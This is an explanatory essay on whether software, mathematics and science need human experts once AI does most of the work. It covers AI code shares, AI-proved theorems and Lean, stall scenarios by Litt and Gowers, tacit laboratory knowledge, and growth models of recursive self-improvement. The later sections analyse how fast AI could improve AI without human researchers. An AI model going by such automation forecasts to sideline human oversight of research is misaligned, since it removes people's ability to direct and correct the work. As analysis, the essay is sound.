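# Whether human expertise remains necessary for technical progress once AI does most of the work

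## What does it mean to ask whether human expertise is still necessary?

AI systems now write most of the new code at leading AI companies, and in 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. The people who used to do this work have expertise, meaning the knowledge, judgement and practised skill that let a person do, check and direct work in a technical field. People disagree about whether software, mathematics and science would keep advancing if humans stopped practising them at an expert level. They disagree partly about facts, but a good deal of the dispute comes from using the word "necessary" to mean different things.

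### How much of the work AI does

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's production codebase as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. Google's share has climbed more steadily. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI wrote a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024 and half by the autumn of 2025. The share has since reached 75%, and human developers review all of the AI-written code.

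Percentages like these measure amounts of text and leave out who decided what the code should do and who noticed when it was wrong. A more useful number comes from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), which reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute something that month. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, finds that AI research and development has not significantly accelerated from end to end.

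Agents now do much of the work. These are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe leaving an agent alone for 11 hours with a program of roughly 205,000 lines in nearly 800 files. Its task was to find causes of slowness that nobody could spot by reading one file alone. In the morning, engineers reviewed the proposed changes, rejected four and shipped two, which cut one kind of preparation time by about 40% in long sessions. This was a launch demonstration by the company that sells the model, so it is a poor guide to how often such runs succeed. But even here, someone had to be able to judge which changes to ship.

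By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour across its whole research staff, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). An hour of an agent's running time does not necessarily achieve as much as an hour of a researcher's work, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such counts. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

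AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Both are on the list that opens *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for mathematics in the Netherlands. Mathematicians can accept proofs like these without following every line because of formal verification, in which a computer checks that a proof or a program meets a precisely written statement. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. The author, human or AI, writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small checking program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results.

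Lean does not check that a theorem matches what its author meant to prove. Suppose an author means to prove something about all whole numbers but mistakenly writes "every whole number that is both even and odd". No such number exists, so any claim about all such numbers is true, and Lean will accept the proof. A person or another system has to read the statement and notice the mistake.

Automated research means research in which AI does most of the steps from hypothesis to written result. In an early case, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted a paper in 2025 by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana. It was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review at a workshop, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report also describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short. OpenAI says it now has what it calls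 an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

When AI automates research on AI itself, the result may be recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which in turn helps to build its own successor. People use this term both strictly and loosely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it to mean a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, has called recursive self-improvement a major factor in that laboratory's recent gains, but The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes an approach in which AI systems assist scientists who design, train and debug the next models. The two companies'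 claims are compatible because they use the term in different senses, and only the strict sense describes a process that would not need experts.

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people acquire by doing and cannot fully write down. An engineer who has spent years repairing one large program may suspect the right file before they can say why. People pass on some of this knowledge in conversation, and the occasions for it can disappear without anyone noticing. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had got stuck. Attendance fell during 2026, apparently because agents are good at this sort of troubleshooting, and OpenAI reports that one team has stopped holding the sessions. The experiments still get fixed, but researchers may no longer learn what they used to pick up while getting help.

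### Output and understanding

"Progress" has two meanings here, which need to be separated before the meanings of "necessary". Output progress is growth in the stock of correct results or working systems, regardless of who produces or understands them. Understanding progress is growth in what a human community can explain, contest and build on. A similar distinction applies to individual findings. A finding is verified if somebody or something has checked that it is correct, and understood if people can also explain, defend and contest it.

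For a long time mathematicians had little reason to distinguish output from understanding. Someone had to think of a proof before anyone could have it, and that person could usually explain it to others. The mathematician Terence Tao calls this condition "proof scarcity" and the new one "proof abundance". Brune and van Erven follow Tao in viewing problem solving as having always been a proxy for deeper goals, such as insight and new concepts. The proxy worked well while every solution required someone's insight. An AI agent that delivers only the solution adds to output, but it adds to understanding only if people then digest the solution.

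### Four senses of "necessary"

Someone who holds that a field needs experts might mean that, without them:

1. results stop coming;
2. results may keep coming, but nobody can trust or use them;
3. nobody can choose the field's goals well;
4. whatever carries on no longer counts as progress.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, no longer claims that results would dry up without human experts, at least for theorems. He wrote that he does not expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes this remark alongside a warning that without adaptation there will be "no more math in 50 years". Read literally, the two forecasts seem inconsistent, since machines that are better than every human at proving theorems are unlikely to leave the world short of them.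 The warning makes better sense if "math" means something that people do.

Trust is harder, because it covers both correctness and accountability. The proof assistant Lean can largely settle whether a proof is correct, but most of science has no equivalent. A hypothesis about a protein needs an experiment, and AI agents can propose hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Validation is therefore likely to be a bottleneck, an input that limits total output however much the other inputs grow, but this does not yet show that the validators must be human.

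Brune and van Erven base their argument on accountability. Securing communications or testing a vaccine involves modelling choices and trade-offs between conflicting interests. Societies know when to trust people who make such choices and have ways to hold them to account, but no such mechanisms exist for AI, so Brune and van Erven conclude that these steps necessarily require human experts. The premise fairly describes 2026, but institutions change, and a legislature could make the company that runs an AI system liable for its choices. It is also not obvious that the accountable person has to be an expert. A director can answer in court for a bridge without being able to calculate the loads on it. Brune and van Erven would reply that people who do not deeply understand the mathematics cannot take responsibility for it. Better AI will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what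 responsibility requires.

Human expertise might still be needed to choose goals. Brune and van Erven point out that mathematics is infinite and nobody can explore all of it, even with AI, so people must decide where to look. At present they do. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every kind of activity grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. Volume of text is a rough measure, since a decision that changes a year's work can fit in one line. Even if people must choose goals, they may not need to be experts. A patient can want a cure for a disease without knowing any biology, though choosing which protein to study first does require that knowledge. The case for experts therefore depends on how many of the choices, from broad aims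 to particular experiments, people want to keep making themselves.

Unlike the other claims, the claim that what remains would not count as progress could not be refuted by any experiment, because it depends on what a field is for. *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026) recounts that Tao put that question to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, describing "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices".

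The question can have different answers depending on what it means, as an invented case shows. It is 2060, and the last human specialist in the theory of error-correcting codes, which let a phone recover a message after noise has garbled part of it, retired years ago. Agents prove several hundred new theorems a year, and Lean accepts every proof. Other agents build the improved codes into phones, and calls get clearer, but nobody alive can explain why any of the recent codes works.

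The field still produces results, so in that sense it does not need experts. But progress in understanding has ended, and anyone who thinks the purpose of mathematics is understanding will say that the field ended with its last specialist. Brune and van Erven's test gives a mixed answer. They hold that a result acquires value through its effect on the mathematical community and on society, and these theorems have a considerable effect on society but none on the mathematical community.

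Whether this imaginary field needs human experts to establish trust and set goals depends on details. Suppose the theorems assume that noise affects each bit of a message independently, but a new kind of transmitter produces noise in bursts. The proofs remain correct, but the phones start to fail. A specialist might have foreseen this. Another agent might have too, and if agents reliably do, the phone company doesn't need the specialist. Any customer can set a goal such as a phone that uses less battery, but no customer will notice that an odd pattern in last year's theorems hints at a new subject worth studying.

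### Today's AI and any possible AI

Whether fields need experts today depends on what current AI can do. A much stronger claim is that fields will need experts whatever AI can do, which requires an argument that holds even if AI is better than people at every step. Writers on both sides shift between these claims without saying so.

Google DeepMind's 88% supports the claim about today but offers almost no support for the stronger one, because the share of Google's new code that AI writes has tripled since October 2024. It is equally unsafe to infer from the 80% of code that Claude writes at Anthropic that the remaining human work will also disappear. If a project takes eight days of building and two days of deciding what to build and judging the result, agents that build instantly cut it from ten days to two, and further improvements in building can't shorten it any more. OpenAI makes the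 same point about its own figures, saying that the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. The 80% figure doesn't show whether AI will also take over the deciding and judging.

Experts who have studied this question closely still disagree. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. According to the report, some observers take the use of AI inside AI companies as evidence that fully automated research is on the way, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Both groups can accept the same figures on present use and still disagree about whether it is a step toward full automation.

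The four senses also differ in how well they hold up if AI improves without limit. Without human experts, results would stop coming only if AI still depended on people for something it could get nowhere else, which is a strong claim about systems nobody has built. No advance in AI could refute the view that only understanding counts as progress, because that view doesn't depend on what AI can do. However, it is also the view least likely to persuade someone who only wants technology that works.

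Timing also matters, because a field might need experts in 2026, have no use for them in 2045, and still suffer in between if people stop learning it before AI can do the work alone. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while a student who starts a mathematics degree in 2026 and goes on to a doctorate will finish in the mid-2030s. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026 the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley that the profession they were training for might not exist when they graduated. If enough students believe that and leave, and the profession turns out to need people for ten years longer than Ono suggested, nobody will be able to train replacements at short notice.

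## Why might a field stall if people stopped practising it?

Research builds on earlier research, so somebody has to understand a result before it can lead to the next one. People mostly learn to do this by spending years producing their own results, partly for pleasure and partly because universities and employers reward the output. If AI produces the results, people are rewarded less for producing them by hand, so fewer acquire the skill. Eventually nobody can understand the growing number of results well enough to build on them.

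The obvious gap in this argument is that AI might do the absorbing too. Anyone who expects a stall has to explain why AI wouldn't do this, or why it wouldn't help if it did.

### Litt's story of a stall

In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, describes a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though the AI has no assumed weakness. The occasion for his account was a one-day summit at OpenAI's offices in August 2026, where about 40 people discussed what would be left for human mathematicians to do, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026). The participants took it as given that AI would become "robustly superhuman" at mathematics. Litt says his scenario is not a prediction, only a picture of where certain existing trends might lead.

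In 2026, mathematicians were posting far more papers, especially in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Meanwhile, they were posting fewer questions and answers on MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians help one another. Some of that decline is older and comes from people moving to chat services, but Litt thinks AI explains much of the drop since early 2025. If AI had only taken over the routine questions, mathematicians might have answered more of the old unanswered ones, but Litt looked for such an increase and found none.

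AI users also kept solving the same problems. Three groups almost simultaneously proved Feige's 1/e conjecture, an inequality in probability theory, and two of them disclosed that AI had found the proof. After Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, OpenAI reproduced it with an internal model. Mathematicians learn little from a second solution of this kind except that existing models can solve the problem.

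Litt imagines a 2027 in which universities still reward papers and solved conjectures. The best career move is then to use AI like a slot machine, having an agent pick conjectures, try to solve them and check the answers, then publishing whatever works. Some people, he says, already produce several short papers a day this way. They gain no expertise, and hardly anyone reads the papers, including the people who submit them. Mathematicians also become more secretive, because models can nearly reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas. Anyone who describes unfinished work in a seminar risks having a listener with a good model finish it first. Several colleagues have told Litt that they are unwilling to discuss work in progress for this reason.

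In the imagined 2028, AI gets good at autoformalization, the translation of ordinary proofs into code that a computer can check, and repairs many errors in the literature. Someone still has to confirm that the code states the intended theorem, but Litt sees no reason why models couldn't do that too. However, the formal version may differ from the published text in ways that readers miss, so mathematicians can trust the statements of old theorems while understanding less of the ideas behind them.

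In one scenario, from 2029 on, models would do everything that human mathematicians do now, including building theories and posing conjectures. People would at most direct computing power toward questions that interest them, and it is unclear who would engage with the answers or how anyone would train a new generation. Litt told The Washington Post that there was a chance of a world with no high-quality mathematics research and no human expertise, though he thinks this extreme outcome is unlikely. A month later, in *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) called a stall "plausibly the default" if academic mathematics does not adapt, though he expects that it will.

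The flood of papers and the duplicated proofs are real. The secrecy probably is too, though the evidence is what a few colleagues told one person. The disappearance of readers and students is conjecture. The claim that research itself would get worse is the hardest to believe, because if models build theories better than people do, it isn't obvious why a lack of human readers should hurt later research.

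One possible reason is that ability is useless without direction. Litt points out that a computer could already prove theorems forever by applying the rules of logic to the axioms, and could pose every conjecture in alphabetical order, but nobody would call that progress. Human readers direct mathematics partly by ignoring most of what they could read. If universities direct it by counting papers instead, a superhuman system will raise that count better than any human could.

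But Litt also imagines a machine with good taste, which concentrates on questions people find interesting, explains its results beautifully and raises fundamental new questions. He thinks mathematicians would still be needed, because the machine's answers would not in themselves produce human understanding. His scenario is therefore a better argument that human understanding depends on mathematicians than that mathematical output does. Litt himself says that institutions could make human understanding stall, but only "possibly" mathematical progress in the abstract.

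Direction could also come from outside universities. *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, an essay from the opposing side, contrasts mathematics with chess. Hardly anyone wants to watch two superhuman chess programs play each other, but a machine that does mathematics better and more cheaply than people is materially useful. A company that needs a theorem will pay for it and won't care who gets academic credit. But customers don't ask for new subjects, and according to *Math after AI* (2026), history suggests it is extremely hard to predict which directions will have practical applications. If customers alone set the direction, AI mathematics would probably thrive where people can say what they want and decline elsewhere. A public funder would have to choose to support the neglected areas, but could do so fairly cheaply, since Litt puts the marginal cost of a relatively good AI result at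 a few dollars.

### Gowers's thought experiment

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, worries more about mathematical culture than about the flow of theorems. His *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (July 2026) responds to a statement on AI that more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed but he had not. He asks readers to imagine a world without AI in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers survive, but he thinks that nobody would have any idea what to do with them, and that reviving the tradition would be extremely difficult and take decades.

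The estimate of "decades" is an informed guess, since nothing like this has happened. The thought experiment is still useful because the texts survive the pandemic, so whatever is lost must have been in people's heads. An engineer who opened a research paper the following year would see its definitions but not why anyone chose them, and would be unable to tell which of its references mattered.

Gowers then considers a case in which AI has removed people's motivation to spend years reaching the level of a research mathematician. After a decade or two, the literature has grown enormously, but no community shares an understanding of any part of it. Almost all of mathematics has become like the areas that survive today only in old papers nobody reads.

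The two cases differ greatly. After the pandemic there are no teachers, whereas in the second case a system that has absorbed the literature can answer questions at any hour. Gowers raises this difficulty himself. He asks why a future ChatGPT couldn't talk briefly with you about your tastes and background and then write the ideal textbook for you, and he gives no reason why it couldn't. He would miss mathematics as a collective endeavour, but he grants that an AI could in principle restore even that by teaching many people the same things. However, he thinks a system capable of such social engineering would raise safety issues of its own.

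Opinions differ on how well AI teaches now. Gowers finds that models are often pretty good at explaining the ideas in a proof. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician, helped write a human version of a proof by OpenAI's model about arrangements of points in the plane. She told The Washington Post that the top models overexplain the easy parts of an argument and rush through the hard ones. Both may be right, since someone talking with a model can ask it to explain the hard parts more fully, which the reader of a finished text can't do. They were describing the models of summer 2026, and later models could well learn to explain better.

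A better teacher doesn't give anyone a reason to study, though, and in Gowers's second case the decline begins with a loss of motivation. Motivation depends on jobs and funding as well as on AI. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, argues that the United States is weakening the system that trains people to understand AI's mathematics just as AI is starting to produce it.

If AI can teach mathematics, however, the loss need not be permanent. Given some keen students, a society could train new mathematicians in much less time than the decades that deciphering would take. Gowers's gloomy outcome would happen only if AI explained mathematics badly or few people cared to learn it. His critics have to assume that AI has picked up, from texts and training, most of what mathematicians carried in their heads. The dispute is about understanding rather than output, because output keeps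 growing in his second case.

### What credit for theorems used to pay for

People might stop doing the work of making results intelligible because it earns them no credit of its own. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia and founded a machine-learning company, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that mathematicians have always given credit for theorems and got the more valuable conceptual work as a by-product.

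Bessis uses his own career as an example. He once wrote a preprint in an obscure part of algebra containing what he regards as his second-best theorem. The proof takes only a few pages, and the hard part was sensing that something like the theorem ought to be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but he then used one of its definitions to solve a classical problem in his area, and that result permanently raised his standing. He writes that the Bessis who solved the problem is a "social parasite" of the Bessis who wrote the definitions, whom he considers a much better mathematician.

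In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes what he calls the honour code of mathematicians, under which "definitions are worth zero points" and the best jobs go to the people who prove the hardest theorems. He compares solving a big conjecture, back when only people could do it, to a cryptographic proof, because it certified that the solver had come up with a genuine conceptual innovation. An AI-generated solution doesn't certify this. Worse, whoever announces it gets the credit, so anyone else has little to gain by supplying the missing definitions and explanations. Bessis once had this effect himself when he claimed what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, which removed anyone else's incentive to write it up.

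A dispute among people who write formal proofs illustrates this mechanism. The mathematicians who maintain Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, had spent years formalizing the work of the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska. According to *The fall of the theorem economy*, the company Math Inc joined the project, drew on the group's insights, stopped communicating, and then announced that its AI had finished the formalization. A computer can confirm that the resulting 200,000 lines are correct, but they lack clean definitions and reusable parts, and there is no longer any social reward for tidying them up. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible layer and a layer of correct proofs that no human has ever understood, which he calls "Mathslop".

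Other results come with even less explanation. Alpöge announced one in a social media post of 24,000 plus and minus signs, which described sets of perpendicular directions in 668 dimensions. Mathematicians had believed such a construction was possible but had never found one. "What are the incentives for people to sort out the mess", Bessis asked The Washington Post. Twenty-five Fields medallists share a version of this worry. *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026) quotes their signed declaration that solving problems is only a proxy for insight.

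A natural reply is that AI could write the definitions too, and Bessis's own example supports this. Once he had the right concepts, he could prove the theorem in a few pages. Good definitions make proofs easier for both people and AI, so a company that wants its models to prove harder theorems has a reason to train them to find good definitions, regardless of what universities reward. The Math Inc case also suggests that clean abstractions help machines as well as people, since Bessis says that no AI could have formalized anything without the human-curated ones in Mathlib. But the concepts AI finds might not make sense to a human reader.

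As of August 2026, people still seemed to be supplying the concepts. One of OpenAI's results was a non-sofic group, an infinite algebraic structure that no finite structure can approximate. The result bridged a gap between two earlier papers by the mathematicians Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly published a paper that simplified it and built on it. Thom told The Washington Post that the concepts had emerged from humans engaging with the proof, and that "it's not yet the AI that does it". This is a single case, reported by someone with a stake in it. It also counts somewhat against Bessis, because Kun and Thom simplified the result even though OpenAI had already received the publicity for it. Perhaps people will work through an AI's results only when they bear on their own research.

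Mathematicians can also change what they reward. Gowers thinks that if one person gets an AI to solve a famous problem and another makes the solution understandable, the second should get most of the credit. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to the question of what will happen to mathematics because it implies that mathematicians are spectators. Bessis's argument is strongest if the old rewards survive and AI remains poor at forming concepts people can use. If either changes, people or AI will do the conceptual work that used to be rewarded through theorems.

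Programmers face a similar problem. *Canonization and the Overhang* (2026) extends Bessis's argument to software, where the question is how to value code that merely passes its tests compared with code that people have worked out together. Peter Naur made a related point about programs in the 1980s. A company has a commercial reason to pay for intelligible code if unintelligible code breaks more often or costs more to change, but pure mathematics has no customers to provide such a reason.

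### What laboratories leave out of their papers

Laboratory science has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, and the argument for human practitioners there starts from what published papers omit. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of solid electrolytes, which carry ions inside a battery. Experienced researchers know that certain recipes reliably produce unwanted by-products that the published instructions don't mention, that some conductivity readings reflect the shape of the sample more than the material, and which families of material several groups have tried and quietly dropped. Little of this reaches print, so a model trained on the papers learns the conclusions without the experience that went into judging them.

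Losing hands-on experience matters most when a result is surprising. If a new material conducts far worse than a simulation predicted, an unwanted compound might have formed during heating, or the accepted theory of how ions move through the material might be wrong. Only the second would be a discovery, but the instrument could give the same reading in both cases. Someone who has made hundreds of such samples has a sense of which to suspect. If those people retire and AI lacks their knowledge, laboratories will dismiss real discoveries as errors and spend months pursuing results that come from faulty samples.

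Two experiments cited by Bisht and colleagues suggest that AI has handled surprises badly. Ding and Li (2025) found that language models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues (2026) examined more than 25,000 runs by agents in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only 26% of cases. It isn't clear that a lack of tacit knowledge caused these failures. Ignoring available evidence is a different problem from lacking a chemist's experience, and better training might fix it without chemists' help.

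The quasicrystal story also favours human experts less than it first appears to. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which accepted theory ruled out for periodic crystals. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. But human experts were hostile to it for several years before they accepted that it came from a new kind of ordered solid, whose pattern never exactly repeats. Shechtman received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery.

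Bisht and colleagues reply that the proper comparison is with science as a whole, where rivals criticise and replicate one another's work. They doubt that AI models would correct one another in this way, because different models tend to produce the same ideas. They asked 12 leading models to propose new hypotheses based on published papers. For papers in materials science, drawing ten hypotheses from ten different models, instead of all ten from one, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. A comparison with ten human scientists, who also read the same journals, would settle the point. AI may narrow human research too. Bisht and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues (2026), whose analysis of 41.3 million papers found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while AI adoption shrank the range of topics that scientists studied by 4.63%.

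The best reply to the argument from tacit knowledge is that machines can acquire this knowledge too. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make chemical compounds. The trials it selected for making new vanadium selenites did better than those chosen by experienced chemists. The knowledge was missing from the journals, but a machine could use it once somebody supplied the notebooks. Bisht and colleagues draw on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's view that people can't put some of this knowledge into words. Even if Polanyi was right, people learn it through practice, and an AI system that ran its own robotic laboratory would get practice too.

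Bisht and colleagues leave open the possibility of AI scientists. They want researchers to film and annotate laboratory procedures, and journals and funders to collect failed experiments. These remedies must be carried out while people still know the work, since only they can annotate the film. If they leave before anyone records what they know, AI has to rediscover it by trial and error, and each trial requires a real experiment.

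Expensive experiments could slow a field even if all its experts stayed. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. So a slowdown after the experts left would not show that the field had needed them. However, good judgement is more valuable when experiments are scarce, because a laboratory that can test only ten of a million candidates depends heavily on whoever picks the ten.

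### What each side has to assume

Anyone who expects output to stall despite very capable AI has to believe either that AI will stay worse than people at something essential, such as judging odd measurements, or that institutions will steer it toward worthless work. The argument can easily shift from output to human understanding. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, say that society will still need mathematicians to formulate and prioritize questions. They concede that AI may eventually do this better too, and answer that mathematics is meant to expand human knowledge, not just to produce more theorems. They may be right, but that is no longer a reason to expect results to stop. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further, calling theorems the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its real product. By that definition,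 mathematics would stall if people stopped practising it, even if AI kept proving theorems.

People who think AI can advance a field alone have to assume that it will choose questions, form concepts and interpret surprises as well as it solves problems. If they also think AI could re-teach people whenever they wished, they must assume that people could catch up. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, observes that as long as doing mathematics includes understanding it, a person can only go so fast, however good the AI is. One way to remove this limit is to leave people out of the work, although dynomight thinks mathematicians could go much faster while still taking part. If an AI worked alone for fifty years, people might then have an enormous amount to learn. But undergraduates now learn in a year or two calculus that took mathematicians generations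 to work out, because later mathematicians found simpler ways to present it. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI could simplify its own discoveries for people as well as those mathematicians did.

Evidence about AI's present weaknesses can't settle this question for long. Litt advises mathematicians against retreating to skills that models still lack, such as theory-building and exposition, because models improve faster than universities change. Gowers's worry about motivation still applies as models improve, since people may choose not to spend ten years learning a subject however well AI can teach it.

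## Could AI that improves itself keep a field advancing without experts?

If people stop spending ten years learning a subject, the field will keep advancing only if AI can advance it without them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

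The modern version of the argument doesn't require new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. A company that had just trained a system capable of AI research could therefore run probably hundreds of thousands of copies on the same chips at 2025 sizes, and many millions within a few years. The copies would look for better software, such as new training methods and more efficient designs, and whatever they found would let the same chips do more research. The earliest copies might each need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand experts, but they would get faster as the software improved.

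The resulting systems would presumably also be better at chemistry and mathematics. This makes the argument a good answer to the stall scenario, because its supporters can admit that today's AI is bad at interpreting odd measurements or choosing research questions. They only have to believe that AI can improve AI and will eventually fix these weaknesses.

### A model of self-improvement

Economists usually start from a model of research that Charles Jones, now at Stanford, published in 1995. Applied to AI, it looks like this:

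growth rate of A = c · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work a chip can do with it. S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually at most 1, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

While people do the research, effort S grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI instead supplies all the effort on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles S, because each chip does twice as much research. S is then proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β).

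If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15% (a factor of 2^0.2). If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling lowers it by about 13%. If the first doubling takes six months, roughly Forethought's estimate of the pace in 2025, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take a little under three years in the accelerating case and about ten years in the slowing case. In the accelerating case, the formula gives an infinite A before the end of the fourth year, but in reality something it leaves out, such as a physical limit, would prevent that.

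A field can keep advancing without an explosion in progress, though people argue mostly about whether progress would accelerate, partly because a sudden explosion would be dangerous. In the slowing case, A never stops growing, and it still improves a thousandfold in ten years with no human researchers. Evidence that λ is smaller than β would therefore be a reason to expect slower progress, but it wouldn't suggest that AI research needs people. The assumption that AI supplies all the effort matters more to that question.

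### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Most researchers report the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If the ratio is above 1, progress accelerates even when the hardware stays the same. Forethought explains this threshold with an imaginary AI workforce that makes progress by writing papers and doubles whenever its software becomes twice as efficient. If the next doubling of efficiency requires three times as many papers as the last, it takes 50% longer. If it requires only one and a half times as many, it takes 25% less time.

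Researchers estimate the ratio by comparing how fast algorithms became more efficient with how fast the research workforce grew. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI for computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares growth in AI's efficiency with staff growth at leading laboratories. It measures efficiency mainly by the falling cost of running models at a fixed level of performance. It also collects estimates by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill.

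| Area | Central estimate of λ/β | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| AI efficiency, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

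Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. The underlying data are also poor. Estimates of efficiency growth in the sources Tadepalli uses range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a small improvement in AI has to help research before acceleration sustains itself. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Under their assumptions, a one-point gain, such as the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, has to make research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9%, by taking a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported and spreading it over the 16 points gained since February 2025. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the benefit per point has been rising,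 so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### A ceiling set by human expertise

The simple growth model treats AI work as a full replacement for human work. The usual reply is that research needs both, and that a shortage of one eventually cancels an abundance of the other. A standard production function expresses this:

output = (0.1·H^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.9·M^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

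H is human expertise, M is AI work, and 0.1 and 0.9 are their weights. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. If σ is 0.5, which means not very easily, the formula simplifies to:

output = 1 / (0.1/H + 0.9/M)

When H and M are both 100, output is 100. Raising M to 10,000 raises output to 917, but raising it another hundredfold, to a million, raises output only to 999. By then the term 0.9/M is close to zero, and output can never exceed H/0.1, or 10H, however much AI there is. Halving human expertise halves this ceiling from 1,000 to 500.

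Losing experts also does more damage as AI becomes more plentiful. Losing half the human expertise cuts output by 9% when M is 100, and by 48% when M is 10,000. If a field let its expertise dwindle while AI took over everything else, people might hardly notice the loss at first.

The multiple of ten depends on the model's assumptions about the work. In Tadepalli's version, research consists of many tasks, and people whose tasks AI has taken over can move to the ones it can't do. If a tenth of the tasks remain human-only and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times what the researchers could produce alone, because ten times as many people work on each remaining task. The ceiling is still proportional to the number of researchers.

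The ceiling disappears if AI can do the human part of the work, even badly. Suppose AI is only 1% as productive as people in the role of H, and M is 10,000. Output is about 590 with no people and the best division of AI between the two roles. With ten times as much AI, it is about 5,900, which is above the old ceiling of 1,000. In this model, AI doesn't have to match expert judgement, as long as more AI can make up for worse judgement.

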